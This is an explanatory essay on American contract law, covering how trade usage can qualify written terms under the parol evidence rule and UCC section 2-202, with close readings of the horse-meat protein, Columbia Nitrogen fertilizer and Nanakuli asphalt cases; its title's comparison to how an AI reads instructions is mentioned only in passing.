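# When trade usage qualifies the written words of a contract, and when an AI may read an instruction the same way

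## The parol evidence rule and the place the Code gives to trade usage

Trade usage is a practice that people in a place, vocation or trade observe so regularly that anyone who deals there may expect others to follow it. In American sales law, a usage can become part of a contract even if nobody wrote it down, and it can change what the written words require. For example, it can determine how many rabbits count as a thousand, or how close to 50% a figure must be when the contract says "50%". The governing text is the Uniform Commercial Code (the Code), a model statute on commercial dealings that the American states have enacted with variations. Two federal appeals show how far courts have taken the use of trade usage. The Fourth Circuit's *Columbia Nitrogen Corporation v. Royster Company* (1971) concerned fixed quantities and prices of fertilizer, and *Nanakuli Paving v. Shell*, ten years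 later, concerned asphalt sold at the seller's posted price. People who give written instructions to AI systems now face a similar problem, since most fields of work have conventions that an instruction does not mention and that sometimes differ from its literal wording.

### What a final writing keeps out

Two companies negotiating a sale may talk for months and exchange letters and drafts before signing one document. If they mean that document to settle the matters it covers, it is a final, or "integrated", writing. Under the parol evidence rule, a party may not contradict a final writing with evidence of earlier agreements, or of oral agreements made at the same time. "Parol" is an old legal word for speech, but the rule also applies to letters and drafts from before the signing. It does not apply to what the parties say or do afterwards.

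Open Casebook's *Interpretation*, a set of teaching materials on contract law, gives two reasons for the parol evidence rule. The rule lets the parties choose which document holds the authoritative version of their deal, and it leaves the court with less evidence to look through. It is harsh because the judge keeps the parties' earlier letters from the jury altogether, rather than telling the jury to give them little weight. But a conversation that cannot come in to prove an extra term may still come in to prove fraud, or to prove that the parties never concluded a contract.

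A writing can be final on some matters and omit others. In one of Open Casebook's examples, an owner and a painter agree orally that he will paint her boat for $500 by July 1, then put only the boat and the price in writing. He finishes on July 15. An older court would presume that the writing was complete, refuse to hear evidence of the July 1 deadline, and give the painter "a reasonable time". A more modern court would ask whether the parties meant the writing to be complete, and would normally hear evidence of the deadline because it adds to the writing without contradicting it. A merger clause, which says that the writing contains the whole agreement, is evidence that the parties meant it to be complete.

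Trade usage fits this scheme badly. The parties did not negotiate it, so it is neither an earlier letter nor an oral side deal. The Code groups it with two other kinds of unwritten background. In a hypothetical example, a mill contracts to sell a bakery "100 sacks of flour a month" for a year. Those words are an express term, meaning a term stated in the contract. If the mill regularly sent 95 sacks under its earlier contracts with this bakery, and the bakery took them as full deliveries, that is a course of dealing, which is how the same two parties behaved in earlier contracts with each other. If the same thing happens month after month under the present contract, it is a course of performance, which is how the parties have behaved under the contract now in dispute. If every mill in the region treats 95 sacks as a good delivery of 100, that is a trade usage, and it may bind the bakery even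 if it has never bought from this mill before.

### Plain words before the Code

Under the common law, many courts heard evidence of usage only if the writing was ambiguous. Those courts would not have let the mill prove that usage, because "100 sacks" looks clear without it.

Virginia had a strict version of this rule. In the Supreme Court of Virginia's *Mathieson Alkali Works v. Virginia Banner Coal Corp* (1927), a coal company had agreed to supply a chemical works for ten years with its "annual requirements of coal", estimated at about 200,000 tons a year. The coal company wanted to introduce testimony that the parties had meant a fixed 200,000 tons. The court held that the clause was unambiguously a promise to buy what the works needed, so outside evidence of its meaning was inadmissible. The dispute did not involve trade usage, but the rule was broad enough to exclude evidence of it,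 and the Fourth Circuit later cited the case as an example of Virginia's old law on the point. Virginia's law was not consistent, however. According to vLex's *Custom and Trade Usage*, a chapter for practitioners in the state, its highest court had also held that written contracts include trade usages unless the parties expressly exclude them.

In *Barnard v. Kellogg*, a case about an 1864 sale of wool, the US Supreme Court tried to limit trade usage according to the purpose it serves. Wool dealers in Boston and New York were said to have a custom that the seller warranted the bales were not deceitfully packed. The Court would not let the buyer rely on it. In the Court's view, usage may only explain what the parties meant, on the theory that they knew of the usage and contracted with reference to it. In a later case, the Court repeated that a usage is inadmissible if it contradicts the contract,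 openly or by necessary implication.

The line between explaining a written term and contradicting it is hard to draw when the term is a number. In the English case of *Smith v. Wilson* (1832), a man had promised to pay £60 per thousand for all the rabbits in a warren, and the court let him prove that a "thousand" rabbits meant something other than 1,000 in that part of the country. Judge Bronson of the New York Supreme Court thought this was contradiction. In *Hinton v. Locke* (1843), he wrote that he would have "great difficulty in subscribing" to the English decision, because usage may not contradict what the parties agreed.

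Ninety years later, the Oregon Supreme Court cited the rabbit case with approval in *Hurst v. Lake Co., Inc* (1932) and explained that the local thousand was 100 dozen, or 1,200. A warren of 19,200 rabbits therefore counted as sixteen thousand, so the price was £960 instead of £1,152. The court also cited a Missouri case in which the lumber trade counted two packs of a certain size as a thousand shingles. A seller who owed 4,000 shingles could therefore deliver eight packs, though they held only 2,500. In another example, bricklayers paid by the thousand were paid for building a wall of a certain size, whatever the number of bricks in it.

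New York had changed its own position by then. In *Walls v. Bailey* (1872), decided by the New York Court of Appeals, a contract set a price per square yard for plastering a house, and the parties disputed whether the doors and windows counted. According to a later opinion from the New York County Courts, the holding was that a plasterer could prove a custom of charging for the whole surface without deducting the openings.

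The Second Circuit's *Nicoll v. Pittsvein Coal Co* (1920) gives the fullest explanation of why courts should do this. Nicoll had a contract for 4,166 tons of coal a month. The seller claimed that a trade usage entitled him only to a share of that tonnage, and Nicoll, who knew of the usage, objected when the seller enforced it against him on a rising market. Judge Hough held that on matters of number and quantity a party need not show ambiguity before relying on a usage. He reasoned that traders write "on top of a mass of habits or usages" that they take as a matter of course, and that someone who knows of a usage will mention it only if he wants to be rid of it. The decision is narrower than this reasoning, because the court expressly left open whether the usage alone would have been enough to go to the jury. Both parties' letter paper also carried printed notices such as "all contracts subject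 to car supply", and Nicoll had gone along with the usage for the first months of the year.

### Fifty per cent protein

*Hurst v. Lake* is the clearest of the old cases because it involved little besides trade usage. In March 1930 Roscoe Hurst agreed to sell W. J. Lake & Company 350 tons of horse meat scraps at $50 a ton. The contract specified "minimum 50% protein" and gave the buyer a discount of $5 a ton on any scraps that analyzed at less than 50%. Hurst delivered 349.25 tons. Of these, 180 tons tested above 50%, and the buyer paid full price. Another 29.25 tons tested at 48.66%, so the discount plainly applied. The parties disagreed about the remaining 140 tons, which tested between 49.53% and 49.96%. The buyer paid $45 a ton for these as well. Hurst said that in this trade anything from 49.5% upward counted as 50%, and he sued for the missing $5 a ton, a total of $700.

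The trial judge ruled for the buyer on the written pleadings, without a trial, so the Oregon Supreme Court had to assume on appeal that the usage existed and that both sides knew of it. The only question left was whether, as a matter of law, such a usage could matter when the contract's words were clear. The court rejected the rule that words must be ambiguous before usage can be considered, though it conceded that the rule is simple and offers some protection against perjured testimony about invented customs. It reasoned that traders who use trade terms are entitled to prove what the terms mean, and that a court has to learn their vocabulary to read their contract.

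The buyer argued that the words were clear and, more persuasively, that the parties had excluded the usage by writing "minimum". The court, with Chief Justice Bean dissenting, answered that on the assumed facts "minimum 50 per cent protein" was itself a trade term. It reasoned that if putting a trade term in a contract were enough to exclude its trade meaning, no trade term in a contract would ever have one.

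*Hurst v. W. J. Lake & Co* (Oregon Supreme Court, 1934) reports the evidence from the trial that followed. A man who had handled by-products at the Swift packing company for 25 years testified that the trade always allowed a variation of half of one per cent. A chemist testified that nobody could measure protein in organic matter more closely than six-tenths of one per cent. The usage therefore has an obvious rationale, since the tolerance is smaller than the error of the test. The buyer called three witnesses, but its manager had written Hurst a damaging letter. In it he told Hurst that he was "absolutely right" about the 49.5% convention, and that it would have governed if the contract had said "50% protein", but he said that "minimum 50%" was different and meant exactly that.

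Hurst won, and the judgment stood, but the letter deserves more attention than it got. It shows an experienced trader who knew the usage and wrongly believed that he had drafted around it with one word. The testimony for Hurst, as the opinion reports it, was about "50%" and guaranteed protein content generally. None of it dealt specifically with "minimum", and the court did not revisit that question because it treated its 1932 ruling as settled law for the case.

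The Oregon judges also preserved a distinction that limits their decision, between interpreting a word already in the contract and adding a new term. Several earlier Oregon decisions had excluded usage, and the court said that in nearly all of them a party had been trying to add a term. The horse meat scraps case clearly involved interpretation, since the usage established what "50" meant. But a usage that reduces a monthly tonnage does not define any word. Judge Hough addressed this problem in *Nicoll*. Following an English opinion, he admitted that a usage that does more than define the words in a sense varies the contract. He allowed it anyway, because traders write down only what they need to settle specially and leave the constant incidents of the trade to implication.

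### What the Code provides

Section 2-202 of the Code keeps the parol evidence rule for sales of goods but allows evidence of trade usage. A party may not contradict the terms of a final writing with evidence of a prior agreement or of an oral agreement made at the same time, but may explain or supplement those terms in two ways. Paragraph (a) allows evidence of course of performance, course of dealing and usage of trade. Paragraph (b) allows evidence of consistent additional terms but, unlike paragraph (a), only if the court does not find that the parties meant the writing as a complete and exclusive statement of their agreement.

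The drafters' official comments, which the Hawaii State Legislature prints with the section, explain the rule. Comment 1(c) rejects the requirement that a judge find the language ambiguous before hearing this kind of evidence. Comment 1(b) rejects the idea that words in a contract take their meaning from legal rules of construction rather than from their commercial context. Comment 2 goes further by telling courts to read the writing on the assumption that the parties took the usages of their trade for granted when they phrased it, which is very close to Judge Hough's account of how traders write. Unless those usages are "carefully negated", by wording specific enough to keep them out, they "have become an element of the meaning of the words used", so silence in the document now counts in favor of the usage.

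Comments are not enacted law, but courts give them great weight. The Fourth Circuit relied on this comment, among other materials, when it held that the Code had displaced Virginia's ambiguity rule.

Article 1, the general part of the Code, defines "agreement" in section 1-201 as the parties' actual bargain, as found in their language or inferred from other circumstances, including trade usage. A usage is therefore part of the agreement from the start. Section 1-303 requires the party who relies on a usage to prove its existence and scope as facts. A court must read the express terms and the usage as consistent with each other wherever that is reasonable. Where it is not, the express terms control, followed in priority by course of performance, course of dealing, and trade usage. Section 1-303 replaced section 1-205, which contained the equivalent rule for dealing and usage in subsection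 (4) when the courts decided the fertilizer and asphalt cases.

The outcome then depends almost entirely on what "consistent" means. In the horse meat case, if a court compares 49.5% with the ordinary meaning of "minimum 50%", the two conflict, so the express term wins and Hurst loses his $700. If the court first reads the usage into the phrase, as comment 2 invites it to do, there is no conflict. The Code does not explicitly say which step comes first, which is probably the main reason courts applying the same sections can disagree.

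New York recently changed the wording of section 2-202 in one respect. The New York Uniform Commercial Code's *Final Written Expression* referred to a final "writing" until June 3, 2026, and now refers to a final "record", which under the Code includes information in electronic form. The sentence on usage did not change. The new wording follows amendments that the Code's sponsors offered to all the states in 2022, and each legislature decides whether and when to adopt them. The Illinois Compiled Statutes' *Final written expression* still used "writing" in June 2024.

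Section 2-202 covers sales of goods, so it does not apply to an office lease or an employment contract. Open Casebook points out that the older approach to outside evidence survives in many places, notably New York. In those places, a judge may still want to see an ambiguity on the face of the document before considering outside evidence of its meaning.

For a sale of goods, a court that meets a disputed usage has four questions to work through, and a party who gets past one of them can still lose on the next:

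1. May the judge or jury hear the evidence at all?
2. Has the party who relies on the usage proved that the trade follows it, and how far it extends?
3. Can the usage reasonably stand together with the express term?
4. Did the parties word their contract specifically enough to keep the usage out?

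## Getting the evidence heard: Columbia Nitrogen v. Royster (1971)

Columbia Nitrogen lost on the first of these questions at trial but won on it on appeal. The company mainly produced nitrogen, and one of its major customers was the F. S. Royster Guano Company, which mixed nitrogen, phosphate and potash into finished fertilizer. Columbia had never bought much from Royster. In the fall of 1966, Royster built a plant that could make more phosphate than its mixing business needed. After long negotiations, the companies signed a contract dated May 8, 1967, with Royster as the seller.

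Columbia agreed to "purchase and accept" phosphate for three years from July 1, 1967. The contract set a minimum of 31,000 tons a year, divided among three products, with a price for each. An escalation clause let the prices move "up or down" with the cost of sulphur, rock phosphate and labor.

| Product | Minimum tons a year | Contract price | Value a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diammonium phosphate (18-46-0) | 15,000 | $61.25 a ton | $918,750 |
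| Granular triple superphosphate (0-46-0) | 15,000 | $40.90 a ton | $613,500 |
| Run-of-pile triple superphosphate (0-46-0) | 1,000 | $0.86 a unit | about $39,560 |
| Total | 31,000 | | about $1,571,810 |

The clauses that the court reprinted do not define the "unit" in the last price, so reading it takes some knowledge of the trade. The figures 0-46-0 are the percentages of nitrogen, phosphate and potash in the product. If a unit is one per cent of a ton, each ton holds 46 units of phosphate and costs $39.56. That is close to the price of the granular product of the same grade, so this reading is probably right. On that reading, the minimum tonnage was worth about $1.57 million a year, or $4.72 million over the three years. The Fourth Circuit valued the contract at approximately $4,750,000, less than one per cent more.

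Phosphate prices soon fell steeply, and Columbia could not resell what it bought at a competitive price. At Columbia's request, Royster lowered the price of diammonium phosphate for three months in 1967, but specified that later shipments would be at the original price. Even the reduced price was well above the market price. Columbia ordered less than a tenth of the first year's tonnage, or under 3,100 tons. When Royster pressed it to take the rest, Columbia offered to accept the phosphate at the current market price and resell it without a brokerage fee. Royster insisted on the contract price, and Columbia refused delivery. Royster then sold the phosphate to the Mobil Oil Company for considerably less than the contract price and sued Columbia for the difference. Royster won a judgment of $750,000, a little under half the contract price of one year's minimum.

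### What Columbia wanted the jury to hear

Columbia argued that the contract should be read in light of how the trade worked and how the two companies had always dealt with each other, and it had evidence of both. Read that way, it argued, the contract did not oblige it to take the minimum quantities at the stated prices.

One was the testimony of people with long experience in the mixed fertilizer industry, who were ready to say that prices and quantities in such contracts were "mere projections to be adjusted according to market forces". Their reason was that a fertilizer buyer has to contract before it knows how much farmers will plant. A drought, a flood, or a government program that pays farmers to leave land idle can cut demand.

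Columbia's other evidence was a course of dealing. Over the previous six years, the two companies had dealt with each other almost entirely through nitrogen sales to Royster and exchanges of stock. Columbia offered to prove that the amounts or prices had repeatedly differed substantially from those in the contracts. Royster had taken none of the goods under four of the contracts, and the differences had reduced Columbia's sales by more than $500,000 in all. A Columbia officer was ready to testify that he had relied on this history when he negotiated the phosphate contract.

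The excerpts of trade testimony that the court printed as typical do not all describe the same practice. In one, the contract tonnage is the buyer's "best estimate of his anticipated requirements", and in another the buyer is bound, at least morally, to buy from the seller whatever he does use. Such a usage would protect a buyer whose customers planted less than usual, but it is a weaker defense for a buyer who could not resell the phosphate at the contract price.

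Another excerpt fits Columbia's position much better. This witness said that once the buyer proves he can get the goods for less, the seller "either meets the competitive situation or releases the buyer from it". Columbia had offered Royster the market price, so by this account Royster should have accepted it or let Columbia go. But the witness then listed the seller's options again and added "or holding him to that price". If he meant the contract price, the custom allowed Royster to do what it did. He may have meant the competitor's price, and a lawyer could have settled this by asking him in front of the jury.

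The most sweeping testimony was that the contracts "were not worth the cost of the paper they were printed on". A witness had never heard of anyone enforcing one in court, and said the business ran on "gentlemen's agreements". This testimony goes too far, because it would leave Columbia with no contract either, and no right to insist on delivery if prices had risen. People in a trade can also regard their contracts as binding and still never sue each other.

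The trial judge excluded all of this evidence before trial. He ruled that usage and course of dealing could not contradict "express, plain, unambiguous language" in a valid written contract, and that this contract, "by virtue of its detail", could not be varied.

### The appeal court's test

The first half of that ruling applied Virginia's old rule about ambiguity, which the Code had displaced. The second half was harder to answer. Royster argued on appeal that a contract with detailed provisions on base price, escalation, minimum tonnage and delivery leaves no room for usage. Judge Butzner, writing for the court, rejected this and held that the test is whether the evidence "reasonably can be construed as consistent with the express terms", however complete the contract looks. He relied on section 2-202, which contains no exception for detailed contracts. If detail were enough to exclude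 usage, the commercial parties who write the most careful contracts would benefit least from the section.

This makes part of the third question part of the first. Before the jury hears any witness, the judge has to decide, from a summary of what the witnesses would say, whether the usage and the contract can reasonably be read as consistent. The standard is low, because the consistent reading only has to be reasonable. That matters for judging the court's next step, which was to look through the contract for signs that such a reading was available.

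The court relied on the absence of any clause that expressly excluded usage (a clause against "verbal understanding" did not count) and on three other features of the writing. The most substantial was that the contract neither permitted nor prohibited price and quantity adjustments in a declining market, which the court thought made it appropriate to turn to usage.

The escalation clause makes the contract's silence less neutral. The parties had thought about how prices should change over three years and had tied the changes to the seller's costs. One natural inference is that they meant prices to change only for that reason. A federal trial court that declined to follow the decision in 1975 described the clause as one that let the seller raise its prices. Goldberg's *A Crib Sheet for Contracts Profs* (2015) corrects this description, pointing out that the clause could lower prices as well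 as raise them, and that Royster did not even use it in the first year, when the price of sulphur rose. This is worse for Columbia's argument, because it shows that the parties had provided for falling prices, though only where costs fell. Columbia's best answer is that production costs and market demand are different risks. A clause that deals with the price of sulphur does not necessarily settle what happens when nobody will pay the contract price for phosphate.

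During the negotiations, Columbia had proposed a clause requiring Royster to match the offers Columbia received from other phosphate producers, and Royster had refused. That clause was very nearly the custom the trade witness described, in which the seller meets the competition or releases the buyer. If the trade already gave Columbia this protection, it is odd that Columbia asked for it, and odder that it signed without it. The officer who said he had relied on the companies' past practice would have had to explain this to a jury. He might have said that he wanted in writing what he believed he already had, which is a normal thing for a negotiator to want. Even so, he knew from Royster's refusal that the seller did not accept the idea for this contract.

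Royster had made its own proposal, that Columbia pay $10 for each ton it declined to accept, but Columbia rejected it. Under that proposal, Columbia could have refused a whole year's minimum for $310,000. Royster was in effect offering to sell Columbia the freedom that Columbia later claimed it already had. Goldberg, discussing contracts generally, points out that a party who gives the other side an option to withdraw will often want to be paid for it. Columbia may have turned the offer down because it thought the freedom was already part of the deal. It may instead have expected to take the phosphate, or preferred to risk ordinary damages. The court had no evidence that would settle which.

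The court considered the two rejected proposals together and concluded that the parties had not stated the consequences of refusing delivery. That is accurate but incomplete, because rejecting the two proposals had different effects. Without the $10 clause, the ordinary law of damages still applied to a refusal. Dropping the matching clause left Columbia with the contract prices, unless the usage changed them.

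The second feature was the heading above the minimum tonnages, "Products Supplied Under Contract". The court thought it significant that the parties had not written "Products Purchased Under Contract". This is the weakest of the reasons, because "supplied" describes the seller's side of the sale, and Columbia had agreed to "purchase and accept" in the opening sentence. The contract also called the tonnages minimums, and Royster promised to provide more if it had the capacity. A figure is not really a minimum if the buyer may freely take less, unless the trade uses the word in a special sense, and none of the excerpts in the opinion is about that word.

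The third was the default clause, which covered a buyer who failed to pay for delivered phosphate but not one who refused delivery. Goldberg's objection seems right. The clause let Royster defer further deliveries or cancel if Columbia paid late, and it had nothing to do with Columbia's duty to buy. A seller does not need a clause to recover damages from a buyer who refuses the goods, because the general law already provides them.

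Royster made this argument too, and the court's reply is better than its reading of the clause. A court must determine whether the buyer defaulted before it awards damages, and that depends on what the buyer agreed to do. Since usage may be part of that agreement, the court must consider it before awarding damages for a shortfall from the written tonnage. But this would be equally true if the default clause had fully covered refusal of delivery, so the clause's omission of refusal adds very little.

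Royster also objected that the testimony concerned buyers and sellers who were both willing to adjust, whereas Columbia wanted to adjust on its own. The court answered that Columbia was trying to prove that mutual adjustments were so common in the industry, and between these two parties, that they had become part of the agreement. This answer doesn't settle what the practice required. If both sides usually agree to a change, it could be because each must agree when the market moves, because each must negotiate, or only because most people in the business are accommodating. Royster's three-month price cut in 1967 is consistent with any of these.

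Together, the textual reasons show that the writing did not clearly rule out the usage, but none of them is evidence that Columbia and Royster had adopted it. The court did not need such evidence to rule the usage admissible, though parts of the opinion read as if the wording positively supported Columbia.

### A new trial, on narrower ground than Columbia wanted

The court set aside the judgment for Royster on the contract claim and sent that claim back for a new trial at which Columbia could present its evidence. It did not find that the usage existed or bound Royster. Columbia would still have had to persuade a jury that the trade behaved as its witnesses said, and Royster could have called its own witnesses.

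The opinion also limits what Columbia could have gained. Ten days after the contract, Columbia sent Royster a purchase order with a printed term on the back reserving the right to change the order "at any time". Columbia argued that by acknowledging the form, Royster had accepted this term as part of the contract. The court disagreed, reading the term as covering the order's shipping and invoicing instructions. It added that neither usage nor prior dealing let a party modify the contract unilaterally, whatever the state of the market. A jury that believed Columbia's witnesses would therefore have had to find a practice with limits, such as a duty to match a lower offer that the buyer could prove.

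The amount of damages was also undecided. To recover the difference between the contract price and what Mobil paid, Royster had to show that the resale was commercially reasonable. Witnesses had disagreed about the market price and about how hard it was to store and sell so much phosphate. The court wanted the next jury to be told that Royster had a duty to get as high a price as it could in the circumstances. A second jury could have rejected the usage and still awarded less than $750,000.

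Columbia lost the other half of its appeal. The jury had rejected its argument that Royster broke antitrust law by using its nitrogen purchases as leverage to make Columbia sign. That argument fits poorly with Columbia's claim that tonnages in the trade were only projections, since a company that believed this would have had less to fear from signing. But defendants often plead alternative defenses, and the court treated these two separately.

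It is unclear whether a second jury ever heard the fertilizer witnesses. Goldberg, writing about the case more than forty years later, mentions neither a retrial nor a settlement. He calls the decision "notorious" for letting usage and past conduct override clear contractual language. That overstates the holding, because the evidence had not overridden any contract language when the appeal ended. Royster had, however, lost its $750,000 judgment and faced the cost of another trial.

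### Were the other contracts like this one?

In 1977 the legal scholar Roger Kirst criticized the court for never asking whether the trade also treated contracts negotiated as carefully as this one as mere estimates. His objection concerns relevance, so it would apply even if every witness had told the truth. Suppose that fertilizer dealers place short seasonal orders on a standard form and regularly take less than they ordered. That practice is good evidence about the next seasonal order but weak evidence about a three-year supply contract that two companies have negotiated clause by clause. On Kirst's test, Columbia should have had to show that the practice extended to such negotiated contracts.

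Victor Goldberg of Columbia Law School later looked into the facts and came to a similar view. His book *Framing Contract Law* (2006) has a chapter on the case, titled "Do as They Say, Not as They Do". In *Transactional Economics* (Gergen, Goldberg and colleagues, 2007), a conference debate about the book, Goldberg said that Royster's was the only three-year contract in the business and that the court had not looked at what any other contract in the industry contained. He also doubted that better drafting would have helped, since the alleged custom seemed to apply whatever the parties wrote. One of Columbia's witnesses had said that the custom held "regardless of the contractual provisions".

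Goldberg's figures make the six years of nitrogen dealings look less like a precedent. Royster had bought under forty contracts, with an average sale of less than $100,000. It sold under one contract, which Goldberg values at nearly $2 million a year, though the contract's own prices and minimums give about $1.57 million. If the four contracts under which Royster took nothing were among the forty, it took something under the other thirty-six. The variances came to a little over $500,000 in six years, while Columbia turned down phosphate worth roughly $1.4 million at contract prices in a single year. But Goldberg goes too far in calling Columbia only an occasional supplier to Royster. Forty contracts in six years is more than six a year, and the court called Royster a major purchaser.

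As Katz (2004) describes, formalist scholars, who favor holding parties to their written terms, argue that much of what looks like custom is a deliberate departure from legal duties, made to keep a customer's goodwill or avoid a dispute. Columbia had an obvious motive of this kind for putting up with the variances. On the view of the evidence most favorable to Columbia, the phosphate contract itself depended on Royster's expected purchase of about $4 million worth of nitrates. A supplier with that much business at stake may forgive a cancelled order without conceding that the customer had a right to cancel.

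Stewart Macaulay, who has long studied how businesses use contracts, gave the same panel a reason to take the fertilizer witnesses seriously. When he was a young teacher, his father-in-law, the retired head of S.C. Johnson, laughed at his contracts course and described a business world in which long-term relationships supplied their own rules and penalties, and "gentlemen's agreements" would be normal. But the story supports Royster too. If businesses rely on their relationships for enforcement, the adjustments may be part of those relationships, and a court that turns them into legal duties gives one party a right that the trade never did.

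In the court's defense, the trial judge had excluded all of the evidence, so no jury had heard how far the custom extended, and nobody had cross-examined the witnesses at trial about long contracts. Differences like those between a nitrogen order and a three-year phosphate contract usually affect how much weight evidence deserves, and lawyers can point them out to a jury. Some witnesses also claimed to be describing agreements like this one; the witness who had never heard of enforcement was speaking of "a contract of this type".

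Kirst's test would be hard to satisfy in the situation Goldberg describes. If this was the industry's only three-year contract, there was nothing similar to compare it with, and Columbia would have lost however firmly the trade held to its custom. Signing for three years instead of one does not by itself end a trade's customs. But companies that depart from the usual form normally have a reason, and Royster had more plant capacity than it could use. A guaranteed buyer for the surplus would have been worth much more to it than a buyer's estimate. The judge could have admitted the evidence and still required Columbia to show why a custom that grew up around smaller contracts should apply to this one. The court gave no instruction on that for the retrial.

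## Proving the usage: Nanakuli Paving v. Shell (1981)

In the asphalt case, a federal jury in Hawaii heard the evidence of usage, whereas no jury had heard the fertilizer witnesses when Columbia won its appeal. The Hawaii jury awarded the Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company $220,800 against the Shell Oil Company. The trial judge then set the verdict aside and gave judgment to Shell, which a judge may do only if no reasonable jury could have found for the other side. The Ninth Circuit reinstated the verdict in *Nanakuli Paving and Rock Company v. Shell Oil Company* (1981). Much of Judge Hoffman's opinion for the court is about what it takes to prove a usage.

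### A paver and its supplier on Oahu

Nanakuli was the smaller of the two major paving contractors on Oahu. The larger, Hawaiian Bitumuls, bought its asphalt from Chevron. In the early 1960s Shell had a small share of the market and no asphalt terminal in Hawaii. It had studied the islands and concluded that it could not sell enough there to justify sending heated tankers from California. Nanakuli was getting only small jobs, such as driveways and service stations, and wanted a supplier that didn't also supply its competitor. In 1963 the two companies signed long-term contracts, and Shell invested about half a million dollars on Oahu. Nanakuli painted its trucks "Shell white" and put Shell's logo on them.

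The contract in dispute dates from April 1, 1969. Nanakuli was borrowing money from a bank to improve its plant, and Shell helped with a further $2 discount on sales above 5,000 tons. The companies matched the length of the supply contract, a little over seven years, to the loan's repayment period. The contract set the price at "Shell's Posted Price at time of delivery".

Read literally, this clause let Shell raise its price on any day and charge the new price on the next delivery. That was risky for a paver on Oahu, because the largest paving contracts came from government agencies, and no level of government accepted escalation clauses for paving materials. A paver based its bid on the current prices of asphalt and crushed rock, waited to hear whether it had won, and bought the materials as the work went on. If a job needed 1,000 tons of asphalt and the price rose by $10 a ton after the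 bid, the paver lost $10,000.

Suppliers addressed this problem with price protection. When a supplier raised its price, it kept charging the old price for work the paver had already committed to, either for some months or for a stated tonnage. It also gave several months' notice of the increase.

### The increase of January 1974

By 1973, the Shell officials who had negotiated the contract were gone, and Shell had moved asphalt sales to a different department. The Arab oil embargo was also pushing up the price of petroleum, from which asphalt is made. In a letter dated December 31, 1973, Shell raised its price from $44 to $76 a ton, effective January 1. Nanakuli received the letter on January 4.

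Nanakuli had already committed 7,200 tons at the old price. Its vice-president, Smith, telephoned Bohner, Shell's representative in Hawaii, to ask for price protection, as he had done after earlier increases. Bohner said he would have to check with Shell on the mainland and expected a refusal. Smith wrote several letters, then flew to California to meet three of Shell's new managers, none of whom had seen the contracts before.

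Of the three, only Chippendale had authority to grant the request. He told a colleague, Fuller, to search the files for written proof that Shell had given Nanakuli price protection before. Fuller found nothing from before 1972 because of the reorganization, and he admitted at trial that he had never asked Bohner. Chippendale refused the request. According to Smith, he said that 7,200 tons was an infinitesimal amount for Shell, but that a concession would set a bad precedent.

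The Ninth Circuit concluded that the new managers had relied on the words of the price term without knowing the background. That explains the 1974 refusal, but it doesn't show that Shell owed Nanakuli anything, since careless managers can still be right about what a contract requires. The episode's narrower significance is that Shell could hardly use the refusal as evidence of what the contract meant, because the people who refused had no part in making it.

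### What each supplier did

The trial judge thought the price term was unambiguous. He reluctantly admitted the evidence of usage because Shell had stated before trial that it had never had a "posted price", only a list price. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit pointed out that the Code allows such evidence even when a term is unambiguous.

Some of the proof came from suppliers of aggregate, the crushed rock that a paver mixes with asphalt. Grosjean, a vice-president at Ameron H.C. & D., testified that his company had price protected pavers since before he arrived in 1962. Nihei, of Pacific Cement and Aggregate, described the same practice at his company from 1960, when he joined it. H.C. & D. didn't require a purchase order or contract from a paver. When it raised its price, Nanakuli listed the projects it had already bid on, without supporting documents, and H.C. & D. charged the old price for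 those projects. "Their word and letter is good enough for us", Grosjean said. None of the aggregate companies had promised price protection in a written contract with Nanakuli.

The evidence about Chevron was more directly relevant, because Chevron sold asphalt. In an affidavit, its asphalt manager in California said that Chevron had routinely price protected Hawaiian Bitumuls for many years. The last occasion before Nanakuli and Shell signed their contract was a price increase of March 7, 1969, less than four weeks earlier, when Chevron protected Hawaiian Bitumuls on 12,000 tons.

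Nanakuli also put Chevron's contract with Hawaiian Bitumuls in evidence. It was a long-term supply contract on the seller's form that did not mention price protection. Judge Hoffman describes its price term once as a percentage of Chevron's price for a California crude oil and once as the seller's posted price. The wording may therefore have differed from Shell's, but both contracts tied the price to a figure that the seller set.

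Nanakuli could show that the only other asphalt supplier in Hawaii had a similar contract with the only other large paver, and that this supplier gave price protection without a written term requiring it. Kirst had found this kind of evidence missing in *Columbia Nitrogen*, and the Ninth Circuit accepted his test as fair.

Shell argued that the evidence was irrelevant because Chevron had once owned all or part of Hawaiian Bitumuls, and a parent company might well hold its price for a subsidiary without feeling obliged to. The court said the connection affected the weight of the evidence, which was for the jury to decide. The trial judge had also told Nanakuli that if Shell attacked the evidence on this ground, Nanakuli could try to show that Chevron protected unrelated customers in California.

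The jury heard almost nothing about Shell's own practice before 1969 because the trial judge had excluded evidence of the two companies' earlier dealings and Nanakuli was Shell's only major customer on the island. But Shell did not identify any occasion before January 1974 when a supplier had refused price protection to an asphalt paver in Hawaii. This omission was significant because Shell had its own representative in such a small market.

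Bohner, testifying for Shell, then weakened its case by volunteering that the company had price protected Nanakuli on the only two increases since 1974, which he called "in effect carryover pricing". Shell apparently wanted to show that it had treated Nanakuli well. Those increases came under different contracts, so they were not a course of performance of the 1969 contract, but they left 1974 as the only known exception.

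Nanakuli's direct evidence of what the parties intended in 1969 was weaker. Smith could say only that there had been "a thought running between the two parties" that something would be done about price increases. Lennox, Nanakuli's president and chief negotiator, was ready to testify that Shell had agreed never to charge Nanakuli more than Chevron charged Hawaiian Bitumuls. The trial judge excluded this under the parol evidence rule, though he let Lennox say that Nanakuli understood it would have the same protection as its competitor. A practice that three other suppliers follow is much easier to check than an unwritten promise, which is easy to invent afterwards.

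### How regular a usage must be

The Code requires "such regularity of observance" that the parties may justifiably expect the practice in their own transaction. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* on usage explain that this standard replaces the old English tests, under which a custom had to be ancient or universal. A new practice can qualify, and it is enough that "the great majority of decent dealers" currently follow it, even if a few who are ready to cut corners do not.

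Whether a usage exists is a question of fact, so it normally goes to the jury. Bernstein (2015) points out in *Custom in the Courts* that the Code gives no guidance on what kind of evidence is sufficient. In the nineteenth century, the US Supreme Court declined to bar parties from proving a usage through a single witness with full knowledge and long experience.

Nanakuli's proof was better than most. Bernstein collected sales cases on trade usage from a standard digest for 1970 to 2007, and could tell what evidence the parties used in 103 of them. In most of these, the parties relied solely on their own testimony or that of their employees. Expert witnesses appeared in at most 31.5%, and no one produced statistics on how often the trade followed the practice. Nanakuli had no statistics either, but its witnesses came from the sellers' side, and sellers have little reason to invent a custom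 of granting price protection because it costs them money.

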